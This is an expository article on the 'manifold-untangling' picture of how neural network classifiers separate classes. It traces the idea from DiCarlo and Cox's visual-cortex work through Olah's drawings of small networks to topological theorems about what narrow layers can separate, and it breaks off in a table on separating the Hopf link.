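# The manifold-untangling picture of neural network classification, and why early circuits research left it behind

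## The picture of layers untangling classes, and where it came from

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as dog or cat. It computes its answer in stages called layers. In the manifold-untangling picture, each possible input is a point in a space, and the inputs of one class form a curved surface. The surfaces of different classes start out tangled together, and the layers gradually stretch and bend the space until a flat boundary can separate the classes.

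Neuroscientists proposed a version of this picture for the visual cortex in 2007, and between 2014 and 2017 it became a familiar way of explaining deep learning. Its best-known drawings come from Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher who later turned to studying single neurons and the weights between them, an approach now known as circuits research. The picture raises two questions. Do trained networks really work this way, and in what sense? And does the picture help a researcher decide what to do next with a network that nobody has explained? It could be true without being helpful in this way, just as knowing that an engine turns fuel into motion doesn't help anyone repair one.

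### What a layer computes

A network handles its input as a list of numbers. For a greyscale image of 120 by 120 pixels the list has 14,400 entries, one brightness value per pixel. A layer turns a list x into a new list h:

h = f(Wx + b)

Here W is a table of numbers, the weights, which gives each neuron in the layer its own weighted sum of the inputs. The list b, the bias, adds a fixed amount to each sum. The function f, the nonlinearity, is then applied to each result separately. It may be tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, or the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without f, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself just a weighted sum. Training adjusts W and b in every layer until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples.

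The list h is the layer's representation of the input. Its n numbers can be read as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron, so a layer is a rule that maps every point in one space to a point in the next. The raw pixels are also a representation, the one the network starts from.

The last layer has a much narrower job. With two classes it is usually a single sigmoid unit, whose output is a probability:

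p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

This exceeds one half exactly when w·h + b is greater than zero. The points where w·h + b equals zero form a line if h has two coordinates, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. With more classes, the last layer is a softmax. Each class j gets a score w_j·h + b_j, and its probability is e raised to that score, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. Classes j and k tie where (w_j − w_k)·h + (b_j − b_k) = 0, which is again a hyperplane. The exponentials make the probabilities change smoothly across the boundary, but the boundary stays flat.

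Researchers have known since the 1960s that a linear classifier can only divide its input space into half-spaces, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) note in their *Nature* review of deep learning. They illustrate why this fails on raw pixels with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and surroundings may have very different pixel values, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may have very similar ones. A classifier that works directly on pixels would have to put the first two photographs in the same class and the other two in different classes.

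In a smaller example, the four corners of a square are split into two classes, with (0,0) and (1,1) in class A and (0,1) and (1,0) in class B. No straight line separates the classes until a layer of two ReLU neurons, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), moves the points. The layer sends the members of class A to (0,0) and (2,1) and both members of class B to (1,0), so the straight line h₁ − 2h₂ = ½ now separates the classes.

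Part of the picture follows logically from this. If a network with such a last layer makes no errors, any two classes must be linearly separable in the representation just before it, meaning that a flat boundary can split them without error. If those classes were not linearly separable as pixels, the earlier layers must have made them so. Finding separable classes just before the output of an accurate network therefore does little more than confirm that the network is accurate. The picture's account of how the layers separate the classes could still be false. The change may not happen gradually, the classes may not form smooth surfaces, or the layers may crush and merge parts of them instead of bending them apart. The four-point example already contains some crushing, since two different inputs end up as one point.

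### Class manifolds

A manifold is a shape, such as a curve or a surface, that looks flat up close. The surface of the Earth is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that natural data lie on or near manifolds of far fewer dimensions than the space they are recorded in. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) motivate it in their survey of the field, *Representation Learning*, by pointing out that most uniformly sampled inputs look nothing like natural ones. For example, an image made of 14,400 random brightness values looks like static, and practically never like a face.

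The usual argument for the hypothesis appears in a footnote to Olah's essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014). As an object gradually moves across an image, grows larger, or changes in lighting, the image traces a continuous curve through image space. Two independent changes trace a surface, so images of a head that can both turn from side to side and nod form a two-dimensional surface, however many pixels the camera has. Olah also cites an experimental finding by Carlsson and colleagues that small patches of natural images form a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside.

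A class manifold is the set of all points that the inputs of one class occupy, in pixel space or in a later layer. The picture also requires the manifolds of different classes to lie apart, which Bengio and colleagues list as a separate assumption called natural clustering. Small movements along a manifold tend to preserve the category, while a straight line between examples of different classes generally crosses a region where data are rare. Given both assumptions, a classifier's task is, in Olah's words, "to separate a bunch of tangled manifolds". Untangling means transforming the class manifolds so that a flat boundary can separate them.

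The argument from sliding and relighting makes a good case that all the pictures of one dog form a manifold, but not that the pictures of all dogs do. Moving the camera or the lamp cannot turn a poodle into a greyhound, so the class might consist of many separate pieces. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues allow for several disconnected manifolds with different numbers of dimensions. They also allow the data to lie slightly off the manifolds, provided that they thin out quickly away from them. This looser hypothesis is more believable than the one that drawings of two smooth intertwined curves suggest.

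### From the visual cortex to deep learning, 2007–2017

The vocabulary of tangling comes from neuroscience. In their 2007 opinion article *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox addressed how primates recognize objects at a glance despite changes in position, size, pose and lighting. Signals from the retina pass along a chain of brain areas called the ventral visual stream, which runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. DiCarlo and Cox treated the activity of each area as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. For the cells that carry signals out of the eye, the space has about a million axes. All the views of one face, which they call Joe, form a curved surface in this space called an object manifold. The views of Sam form another. At the retina, the two surfaces are like sheets of paper crumpled together. They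 never cross, so the information needed to tell Joe from Sam is present, but no flat boundary can separate the surfaces. DiCarlo and Cox proposed that each area flattens them somewhat, and that by IT a single downstream neuron can tell the faces apart with a weighted sum and a threshold. In *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?* (2012), DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust stressed that the visual stream can only reformat the information about identity that the retina supplies, not add to it.

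DiCarlo and Cox had direct evidence for only part of this hypothesis. Recordings from monkey IT cortex supported the end point, but the illustration of manifolds untangling relies on simulated neurons. DiCarlo and Cox passed images of the two faces through 500 model V1 cells, built from standard edge filters, and the manifolds stayed tangled. Another 500 model IT cells gave flat, separate manifolds, but those cells were built to have smooth tuning to identity and pose, and DiCarlo and Cox concede that nobody yet knew how to compute such responses from real images. The illustration therefore shows what success would look like, and DiCarlo and Cox offered only conjectures about how the brain achieves it. V1 has roughly a hundred times as many neurons as the retina has output cells, which may help because flat cuts are easier to find when data is spread over more dimensions. The brain may also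 learn from timing, because successive moments of vision usually show the same object under slightly different conditions.

DiCarlo and Cox did claim that the view should change what neuroscientists do. Researchers could measure how well a linear classifier performs on the activity of a whole population of neurons at every stage, and compare models with brains in the same way. If each IT cell responded to Joe identically in all poses, his manifold would shrink to a point and the information about pose would be lost. A population of cells whose responses vary with pose can represent both identity and pose, on manifolds that are flat and lined up with each other. DiCarlo and Cox therefore wanted neuroscientists to pay less attention to the response properties of individual IT neurons. Borrowing a comparison from the vision scientist David Marr, they likened this work to studying feathers in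 order to understand flight. Olah's later work took the opposite view on this point.

Yoshua Bengio's group at the Université de Montréal arrived at a similar geometry by asking what makes a representation good when there are no labels to predict. Their answer was disentangling, which means giving each underlying factor of variation, such as identity, pose or lighting, its own coordinates. Despite the similar name, this is a different goal from untangling, because a hyperplane can separate dogs from cats even when pose and lighting are spread across every axis.

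In *Better Mixing via Deep Representations*, Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues (2012) conjectured that representations which disentangle factors better also unfold the manifolds near which data concentrate. If a manifold is flat, the midpoint between two points on it also lies on it, so they tested the conjecture by averaging pairs of images at different depths of a network and converting the averages back into pixels. Averaging the pixels of a face and its 200th-nearest neighbour produced two overlapping mouths, while averaging at the second layer produced one mouth. For nearest neighbours, depth made no visible difference, as one would expect if even a curved manifold is nearly flat over short distances. These networks had learned to model images without labels, so the result supports unfolding in general but provides little direct evidence about classifiers.

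Ozair and Bengio (2014), in *Deep Directed Generative Autoencoders*, later made flattening a training objective, rewarding a network for codes whose coordinates vary independently. They also noticed that, in earlier work on handwritten digits, the manifolds of two digit classes had moved closer together in the deeper layers yet become easier to separate. Classes can be untangled without being pushed far apart, because a flat boundary can fit between two flat manifolds that lie close together.

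Olah's essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* appeared on 6 April 2014. Its documented connections are with the Montréal group. Olah discusses contractive autoencoders, a method developed there, and thanks Bengio first. He does not cite DiCarlo and Cox. The essay added complete drawings of very small networks to the existing metaphor, along with theorems about what narrow layers can never separate. Olah started from the fact that people found it hard to understand what a network was really doing, but most of his practical suggestions were about design. He doubted that standard layers were good at manipulating manifolds and sketched alternatives. He qualified his claim about real data, where he thought the topology was worth considering "if you take the manifold hypothesis really seriously".

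A year later, LeCun and colleagues reprinted one of his drawings in the opening figure of their *Nature* review. It shows a network with two inputs and two hidden units bending a grid until a line can split two curves, though according to the caption, practical networks have tens or hundreds of thousands of units. The accompanying text says that hidden layers "can be seen as" distorting the input so that the categories become linearly separable by the last layer. This is a metaphor, and the review offers no measurement of it in a large network. LeCun and colleagues also describe image networks as detecting edges, then arrangements of edges, then parts of objects, then whole objects. Both descriptions may be true of the same network, but the first concerns the shape of a cloud of points, while the second concerns what each learned feature responds to.

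In the abstract of *Why Deep Learning Works* (2016), Brahma, Wu and She present the flattening of manifolds in the higher layers as one possible reason for the success of deep learning, but say it is unclear how to measure this flattening. (They call untangling "manifold disentanglement" in the subtitle.) In *Toward a Geometric Theory of Manifold Untangling* (2023), Li and Wang trace the untangling problem to DiCarlo and Cox and credit Brahma, Wu and She with some quantitative evidence for flattening.

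The formal model came from Hauser and Ray, in *Principles of Riemannian Geometry in Neural Networks*, a conference paper of 2017 that credits Olah and the *Nature* review for the idea. In their account the data manifold itself never moves. Each layer only changes the coordinates that describe it, much as a cartographer redraws the same globe in another projection, and training looks for coordinates in which hyperplanes separate the classes. Hauser and Ray measure distance at the output in the ordinary Euclidean way and then carry that measure back through the network. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the output coordinates with respect to those at some earlier layer, a small step dx at that layer has squared length

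ds² = dxᵀ JᵀJ dx

Two images that lie far apart as pixels may be close by this measure, so it can be used to find which differences between inputs a given network nearly ignores. Hauser and Ray also show that a residual network, whose layers add a correction to their input instead of replacing it, approximates a differential equation. In the limit of many layers, the points flow smoothly from the tangled arrangement to the separable one.

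The mathematics is exact, but it had little connection to the networks used in practice. The experiments use toy data such as two interleaved spirals in the plane. Hauser and Ray also note that ReLU, by then the most popular nonlinearity, is not reversible, so an ordinary ReLU layer is not a proper change of coordinates. They called the geometric view "a more minority perspective" and wrote that most researchers understood networks as learning successive representations of the data, such as the hierarchy that an image network builds up.

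## Networks small enough to draw

In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, Olah worked mostly with networks with only two or three neurons per layer. When a layer has two neurons, anyone can plot its representation of the data set completely on a plane. Olah claimed that such drawings let people "completely understand the behavior and training" of these networks. His examples include a pair of curves, pairs of spirals and a few intervals on a line.

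### Curves and spirals

The first data set consists of two curves on a plane, and the network has to decide which curve a given point came from. No straight line separates the curves, so a network with no hidden layer fails, but one hidden layer is enough. Olah drew the result in two ways. The boundary between the classes is curved when the points are plotted in their original positions, and straight when they are plotted where the hidden layer puts them. Both drawings show the same boundary, because the curve consists of exactly those inputs that the hidden layer maps onto the straight line.

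Two still drawings don't show which part of the first became which part of the second, so Olah animated the change. A tanh layer computes tanh(Wx + b), and he ran its three operations one after another, with a clock t going from 0 to 1 in each:

1. x becomes P(t)x, where P(0) leaves every point in place and P(1) is the weight matrix W.
2. x becomes x + tb.
3. x becomes (1 − t)x + t·tanh(x), separately for each coordinate.

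The first stage rotates, stretches and shears the plane, and the second slides it. The third stage, where all the bending in the animation happens, squashes the plane into a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. A coordinate of 3 moves to 0.995, while a coordinate of 0.1 hardly moves, ending at 0.0997. Lines parallel to the axes stay straight under this squashing, but slanted lines bend, and the first stage usually leaves the grid at a slant.

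In the first stage, moving every weight steadily from its starting value to its final one can collapse the plane. If W is a half-turn, for example, the whole plane shrinks to a single point midway, then grows back upside down. Turning the plane gradually avoids this. Olah showed that a suitable path exists whenever the determinant of W is positive. If the determinant is negative, W includes a mirror reflection, and swapping two neurons solves the problem. The network goes from x to h in a single calculation, so only the first and last frames show what it computes. The illustrator chooses the frames in between from many possible paths.

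The spirals are harder. One of Olah's networks, with four hidden layers, separates two slightly entangled spirals. Another, also with several hidden layers, fails on two that are more entangled. Olah considered spirals very challenging but technically possible to separate, unlike a disc and the ring around it, which no network made of two-neuron layers can separate. Weights that separate the more entangled spirals therefore exist, but training didn't find them.

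Spirals already had a long record as a test for neural networks. Lang and Witbrock (1988), in *Learning to Tell Two Spirals Apart*, credited the task to Alexis Wieland of the MITRE Corporation and described it as easy to visualize but hard for a network to learn. In the standard version, each spiral has 97 points and coils three times around the origin. *Two Spirals*, a benchmark description maintained by Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon University, lists results from several groups. A network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units learned the task in 13,900 passes through the data, while one with 16 and 8 units needed 300,000. Both results are unpublished, and the file gives only one figure for each network, so much of the gap may be due to luck.

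The same file shows how much luck can matter. Russell Leighton, also of MITRE, trained a network with three hidden layers of five units, which needed 2,680, 4,252 and 5,097 passes on successive runs. In other tests his times varied widely, and a few runs got stuck with one or two points misclassified. Olah's essay has one animation of a success and one of a failure. These show that both outcomes happen, but not how often, or how tightly the spirals must wind before most runs fail.

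### Three intervals on a line

Olah's smallest example, simple enough to work through by hand, has single numbers as inputs. Class A is the interval from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B is two intervals, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1.

A hidden layer with one sigmoid unit can't separate the two classes. The unit's output either always rises or always falls as x grows, so the outputs for class A lie between the outputs for the two pieces of B. The last layer has only one threshold, so it can't separate A from both pieces of B. Stacking more one-unit layers doesn't help, because each one also preserves or reverses the order of the points.

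Two hidden units are enough. Olah described one that switches on when x passes −1/2 and another that switches on when x passes 1/2. He gave no weights, but a slope of 20 works well:

h₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x + 1/2)))

h₂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 1/2)))

| x | Class | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −2/3 | B | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| −1/3 | A | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
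| 0 | A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | A | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 2/3 | B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 1 | B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With h₁ on the horizontal axis and h₂ on the vertical axis, the original line becomes a path from (0,0) to (1,0) to (1,1). The two pieces of B are at the ends of the path and A is at the corner. The straight line h₁ − h₂ = 0.5 cuts off the corner and so separates the classes. With output weights of 10 and −10 and an output bias of −5, the network gives class A a probability of 0.99 at x = 1/3 and 0.01 at x = 2/3.

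This is a small example of untangling, done by bending a line. But Olah explains why it works by saying what each unit detects, without mentioning bending. If the first unit fires and the second doesn't, x must be in A. His explanation already relies on features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents. Here the features are "x is above −1/2" and "x is above 1/2", and the output weights combine them into "the first but not the second".

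In *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen shows how a network of sigmoid units can approximate any continuous function. A unit with a large weight w and a bias b acts as a step at x = −b/w, and subtracting one step from another leaves a bump. Nielsen points out that each unit can be read as an if-then-else statement. With enough pairs of units, the network can place a bump of any height over every small stretch of the input, which makes it in effect a lookup table. He can set the weights by hand, without training, because he knows what each unit is for.

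If the slope drops from 20 to 2, both units rise slowly across the whole range, and they can hardly be said to detect anything. But the difference h₁ − h₂ is still 0.42 at x = 1/3 and 0.33 at x = 2/3, so the line h₁ − h₂ = 0.38 separates the classes. The path still bends, only less sharply. In this example the geometric explanation works for any positive slope, while the explanation by features needs units that respond more or less like switches. Only experiments can show whether the units of large trained networks respond to recognizable things.

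When the units are switch-like, we can use either account to predict the effect of a change to the network. Suppose we delete only the second unit. In the feature account, the network no longer has a unit that detects when x has passed 1/2, so it puts the right-hand piece of B in class A. In the drawing, the deletion flattens the path onto the horizontal axis, and the right-hand piece of B lands on top of A. This is easy to see in the drawing because the vertical axis is the second unit's activation.

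### Why the drawings were convincing

Olah gave the main reason in a follow-up essay, *Visualizing Representations* (2015). With two or three neurons per layer, the whole representation is visible, so anyone with a question about what the network is doing "can just look". Viewers also don't need expertise to recognize success, because they can see whether a line fits between the classes. And because the points move smoothly, a viewer can follow one arm of a spiral from the first layer to the last.

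The smooth motion is also the most misleading part of the animation, because a viewer could easily conclude that networks untangle classes little by little when much of the gradualness comes from the animation itself. If the spirals are a little less wound after each layer, the network did unwind them in stages. But the in-between frames within a layer would look just as gradual if that layer did all the unwinding at once.

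According to *GAN Lab* (2018), Olah's essays and Andrej Karpathy's browser demonstrations inspired many interactive tools for beginners, most of them for simpler networks than the kind that paper visualizes. The best known is TensorFlow Playground, which Smilkov, Carter and colleagues built so that people could train tiny networks without writing code, and which Google later used in its machine-learning course. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (2017), their paper on the tool, reports that onlookers laughed and even gasped as they watched a network try and fail to classify spirals. Smilkov and colleagues didn't test whether users came to understand networks better, and they note that animation has not always helped in teaching, although the evidence for simulations is good.

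Playground took its inspiration from Olah and also uses data sets of points on a plane, including spirals. It draws a small heat map for each unit instead of moving the points as Olah does. The map shows how strongly the unit responds to every position in the original plane. In the first hidden layer, each map is essentially split by a straight line, and later maps combine these into curved regions. Users can also feed the network ready-made inputs such as x₁². A similar input, x², would let a single threshold separate the classes in Olah's interval problem without a hidden layer, because x² is at most 1/9 in class A and at least 4/9 in class B.

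In some of the Playground networks that Smilkov and colleagues show, several units in the first hidden layer already more or less classify the data, and many others have little effect on the result. A user can see this at a glance from the heat maps and remove the redundant units.

### What a wide layer takes away

When a layer has only two neurons, a researcher can see the neurons and the shape of the data in the same drawing, and doesn't have to choose which to base an explanation on. A wide layer can't be drawn directly. In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah's example of "a very simple network" for reading handwritten digits takes 784 numbers as input and has a hidden layer of 100 neurons, so its representation is a cloud of points in 100 dimensions.

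One way to cope is to look at a few neurons at a time. ConvNetJS, the demonstration by Karpathy that Olah recommended, redraws the transformed grid as a network trains, but only for two neurons at once. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 such pairs. Even a complete set of these plots can show tangled classes when the layer has already untangled them. Suppose a layer has three neurons, each either 0 or 1, and class A consists of the inputs that switch on at least two of them. The plane h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 1.5 separates A from everything else. But in a plot of any two neurons, the points (0,1) and (1,0) each include inputs from both classes, because the class there depends on the third neuron.

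Heat maps avoid this problem, since a unit's map covers the input plane no matter how many other units the layer has. But they only work if the input has two dimensions. Sampling 100 values along each axis takes 10,000 points for a plane, and 10^1,568 points for an image of 784 pixels. In a later note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah argued that any method for understanding networks has to cope with the exponential growth of the input space as dimensions are added. He wrote that toy networks with low-dimensional inputs allow full understanding "by dodging the problem".

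It is also unclear how much of what the drawings show would carry over to a wide network. Just after the failed spirals, Olah remarks that the tasks are only challenging because the networks are so narrow, and that they would be quite easy for wider ones. A layer of two neurons has to unwind a spiral within the plane, but a layer of 20 is not confined to two dimensions, so the slow unwinding in the animation may result from the same narrowness that made the network possible to draw.

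Folding is one such option. If two ReLU units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), their sum is the absolute value of x, which folds a line in half at zero. In the interval example, this lays the two pieces of B on top of each other, so a single threshold at 1/2 separates the classes. Keup (2022), in *Origami in N dimensions*, argues that the intuition of folding carries over from low dimensions to high ones, and that folding is powerful as long as layers are wider than the data has dimensions, because the network can then pick out islands of one class inside another. If he is right, people can learn about large networks from small drawings, provided the drawings show the right operation. Keup also predicted that as classes become separable, some neurons should develop response curves with two separate peaks. He found such neurons emerging during training in a network that classifies poker hands.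 He had to examine the responses of single neurons to check this, because the shape of the data alone would not have settled it.

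## Theorems about what layers can and cannot separate

In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, Olah proved that a tanh layer with as many outputs as inputs is a homeomorphism if its weight matrix W is invertible. A homeomorphism is a continuous transformation with a continuous inverse, so the layer can stretch and bend the space but can't tear it, fold it or glue parts of it together. This limits what a narrow network can separate, however many layers it has.

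### Why a tanh layer is reversible

The layer computes h = tanh(Wx + b) in three steps, each of which is a homeomorphism:

1. Multiplying by W is continuous, because each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Multiplying by the inverse matrix W⁻¹ undoes it and is continuous for the same reason.
2. Adding b is continuous, and subtracting b undoes it.
3. Applying tanh to each coordinate is continuous. Because tanh always rises, different numbers never give the same output, and its inverse, artanh, is continuous between −1 and 1. This step squeezes the whole space into the inside of a cube.

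A composition of homeomorphisms is a homeomorphism, so the layer has a continuous inverse, x = W⁻¹(artanh(h) − b), defined for every h inside the cube. Any stack of such layers also has a continuous inverse. The proof also works for the sigmoid and for softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, but not for ReLU itself, which isn't invertible.

The weight matrix W lacks an inverse only if its determinant is exactly zero, which almost never happens with random starting weights. The equal-width requirement excludes far more networks, since most practical networks change width between layers.

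### A disc inside a ring

In Olah's main two-dimensional example, class A is a disc of radius 1/3 around the origin, and class B is a ring around it, between radii 2/3 and 1. He claimed that no network of any depth can separate them unless some layer has at least three hidden units.

A disc is hard to separate from a ring around it because of how the two lie in the plane; their shapes would be the same if they were side by side. A tanh layer transforms the whole plane, including the gap between the classes, so if the layer is a homeomorphism, it keeps the disc inside the ring.

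Olah's proof has two cases. Suppose first that every weight matrix has an inverse. Then the transformed ring still surrounds the transformed disc. Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019), in *Augmented Neural ODEs*, spell out why no straight line can separate the two. Take any point p of the transformed disc and draw a line through it. The line crosses the ring on both sides of p, say at q₁ and q₂, so p = λq₁ + (1 − λ)q₂ for some λ between 0 and 1. The last layer's score, w·h + b, is then the same weighted average at p:

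score(p) = λ·score(q₁) + (1 − λ)·score(q₂)

If the score is positive everywhere on the ring, it is also positive at p, so a network that classifies every point on the ring correctly misclassifies every point in the disc.

Suppose some weight matrix has determinant zero, and let W be the first such matrix. There is a direction v with Wv = 0, so moving a point along v doesn't change the layer's output. Moving along v from a point of the disc eventually reaches a point of the ring. These two points have the same output, so no later layer can separate them. The same problem occurs in a layer with only one unit.

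*A Topological Framework for Deep Learning* (Hajij and Istvan, 2020), which traces its approach to Olah's essay, applies the second argument in any number of dimensions. If the first layer has fewer units than there are inputs, some direction in input space has no effect on the output. The network then can't separate a ball of radius 0.9 from a surrounding shell between radius 1 and radius 2, whatever the later layers do. Olah's network for handwritten digits has such a first layer, but it can still classify digits because their images don't fill a 784-dimensional ball. So a theorem of this kind applies to a real network only if the data have the shape it assumes.

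Olah also trained a network with one hidden layer of two units on the disc and ring. It got stuck in a poor solution but still reached 80% accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret because he didn't say how many points were in each class. The ring has five times the area of the disc, so if he spread the points evenly, labelling everything as ring would score 83%. If the classes had equal numbers of points, 80% would be a much better result.

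The theorem rules out a perfect score but sets no lower limit on the error. For example, a network could assign class A to the disc and a channel 0.1 wide running from it out through the ring. A single open curve bounds this region, and a homeomorphism of the plane can straighten that curve into a line. The network would misclassify only about 2% of the ring, and a narrower channel would reduce the error further. Olah described a similar shortcut, in which a network pulls the classes apart and stretches the tangled part as thin as possible. He suspected this was a dead end for training, but conceded that someone who only wanted good accuracy might not care. On a finite sample, the channel can run between the data points, so the network can get a perfect training score without contradicting the theorem.

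### Adding a dimension

The obstacle is narrow layers, not the data. Hajij and Istvan point out that if the classes are closed sets that don't overlap, Urysohn's lemma guarantees a continuous function that equals 0 on one class and 1 on the other. Large enough networks can approximate any such function.

For the disc and ring, one extra dimension is enough. If each point (x₁, x₂) is given a height equal to its squared distance from the origin, x₁² + x₂², then every point of the disc is below 1/9 and every point of the ring is above 4/9, so a flat plane at height 1/4 separates the classes.

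This example only illustrates the idea, since a tanh or ReLU unit doesn't compute a squared radius, but three ordinary units can have much the same effect. For example, three ReLU neurons could have no bias and weight vectors of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart. At distance r from the origin, their outputs would add up to between 0.87r and r. The sum would be below 0.34 on the disc and above 0.57 on the ring, so the plane h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 0.45 would separate them. Olah called the problem trivial with a third hidden unit, and his network learned a representation that a plane could divide.

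Dupont and colleagues used this reasoning to change the design of neural ODEs, which are the continuous limit of the residual networks (ResNets) that Hauser and Ray studied. A ResNet layer outputs h + f(h), with a skip connection carrying h forward unchanged. In a neural ODE, each input moves along a path given by the differential equation dh/dt = f(h, t), and a numerical solver calculates where it ends up. Two paths can never meet, because the equation has only one solution when run backwards from any point. The whole transformation is therefore a homeomorphism, and a neural ODE followed by a linear layer can't separate the disc from the ring. A ResNet moves points in discrete steps, so a layer with f(h) = −2h can swap the points −1 and 1, which continuous paths on a line could do only by crossing.

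In the experiments, neural ODEs did eventually learn to approximate the disc-and-ring function in two dimensions, because the paths could squeeze between the sampled points of the ring. But the transformation became complicated, and the solver had to evaluate f more and more often as training went on. The network also did badly on slices of the data withheld from training.

Dupont and colleagues solved this by appending zeros to each input, which gives the paths extra dimensions to move through, so the inner disc lifts out of the ring. With equal numbers of weights, the same change also raised average test accuracy on images, from 96.4% to 98.2% on handwritten digits, from 81.0% to 83.5% on photographed house numbers, and from 53.7% to 60.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

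This is a real but modest case of a topological argument leading to a better design. The augmented networks were still slower than ResNets. NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, noted in its meta-review that the theoretical result went back to 1955 and that researchers already used wider layers in ResNets. The image results also don't show that some classes surround others, because extra dimensions make the paths simpler whether or not they do, and that alone could explain the improvement.

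### Linked classes

Olah thought it unlikely that cat images completely surround dog images, and turned to links as a more plausible obstacle. A link is a set of closed curves that don't touch, such as two rings of a chain. If a continuous deformation can pull the curves apart without letting them cross, they form an unlink, even if they look tangled.

Mathematicians call such a deformation an ambient isotopy. This is a continuous family of homeomorphisms of the whole space, one for each time t from 0 to 1, that starts with every point in place and ends with the new arrangement. Olah's animation of a tanh layer is an ambient isotopy if W is invertible and the layer has more than one unit, though sometimes two neurons must be swapped. The squashing stage also keeps different points apart, because it preserves the order of values in each coordinate.

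A network made of such layers, each three units wide, can therefore separate two closed curves in three dimensions only if they form an unlink. Olah left open whether such a network can separate every unlink. He thought linked rings were unlikely to occur in real data, but that higher-dimensional versions plausibly do.

Links can be separated in a space with enough dimensions. Olah cites a result that all n-dimensional manifolds can be untangled in 2n + 2 dimensions, though he adds that he knew very little knot theory. The number comes from counting dimensions. An n-dimensional surface sweeps out a region of n + 1 dimensions as it moves. In a space of N dimensions, a small adjustment is enough to make this region miss another n-dimensional surface if (n + 1) + n is less than N, just as two straight lines in a room usually miss each other. This holds when N is at least 2n + 2, so four dimensions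 are enough for curves, where n is 1.

This weakens the case for expecting links in image data. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so smooth class manifolds of up to 1,535 dimensions could be untangled in pixel space without extra width. The manifold hypothesis assumes far fewer dimensions than that. Links could still matter if the classes have far more dimensions than the hypothesis suggests, or if a narrow layer maps them into a low-dimensional space.

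### The linking number

Olah's proofs don't cover ReLU, which merges points. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, close this gap using the linking number, which counts how many times one closed curve winds through another. To find it, draw both curves on paper with a direction along each. Mark every crossing between them as +1 or −1, depending on how the strands pass, and halve the total. Two interlocked rings, known as the Hopf link, have a linking number of 1 or −1. There is also a formula, due to Gauss:

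link(X, Y) = (1/4π) ∮∮ (x − y)·(dx × dy) / |x − y|³

where x runs along one curve and y along the other.

Ren and Lim consider networks that take points in three dimensions and have three units in every layer. Their proof that no such ReLU network can separate linked curves goes as follows:

1. The linking number is always a whole number, and it changes continuously as the curves move without touching. It therefore stays the same unless the curves collide.
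2. If a plane separates two curves, each can shrink to a point on its own side. The linking number of two separate points is zero, so the curves also had linking number zero.
3. A weight matrix with an inverse preserves the linking number, apart from its sign.
4. ReLU preserves it too, unless it makes the curves collide. Move every point x gradually to σ(x), where σ is ReLU, through (1 − t)x + tσ(x). If two points differ in some coordinate, with x below y, then σ(x) is at most σ(y), so x stays below y until the last moment, t = 1. Only then can they merge.
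5. A weight matrix without an inverse makes linked curves collide. Suppose it didn't. Slide one curve along a direction v with Wv = 0. The layer's output doesn't change, so the curves never touch on the way, yet far enough along a plane separates them. By the second step, they weren't linked to begin with.

So after any number of layers, the curves either are still linked or intersect, and either way a plane can't separate them. The proof requires only that ReLU is continuous and never decreases, so it also covers tanh, the sigmoid and every other continuous monotone nonlinearity. It also generalizes to d dimensions and layers of width d, for closed manifolds of dimensions m and n with m + n + 1 = d and a nonzero linking number. In the plane, a point and a circle around it meet these conditions, so Olah's claim about the disc and ring also holds for ReLU.

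Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, had already shown that a network of any depth can't approximate a function with a closed contour if its hidden layers are no wider than its input. This covers the disc and ring, since a function that separates them needs a closed contour between them. Yang (2025), in *Dimensionality reduction and width of deep neural networks*, had stated a theorem about linked sets much like Ren and Lim's. But Yang's deformation for ReLU doesn't obey the composition rule in the paper's own definition, so Ren and Lim's argument is safer to rely on.

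### Four ways around the theorem

Ren and Lim list four ways for a network to avoid the obstruction, one of which is width. A ReLU network with d + 1 units per layer can separate any closed, bounded, non-overlapping classes in d dimensions. To do this, it only has to approximate a function with a different value on each class, not pull the classes apart.

The others allow a layer of width d to fold. A nonmonotone activation falls over one range and rises over another, as the absolute value does. GELU, which is common in the transformers behind current language models, dips slightly below zero for negative inputs before it rises. Skip connections make folding possible with ReLU, because |x| = x + 2·max(0, −x), where the skip connection carries x past the layer and the layer adds the second term. Attention, which transformers use to mix information from different positions in a sequence, can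 produce a smooth V-shaped curve that also folds inputs near zero.

Ren and Lim give a sequence of folds that separates the Hopf link without a fourth dimension:

| Operation | First ring | Second ring |
|---|---|---|
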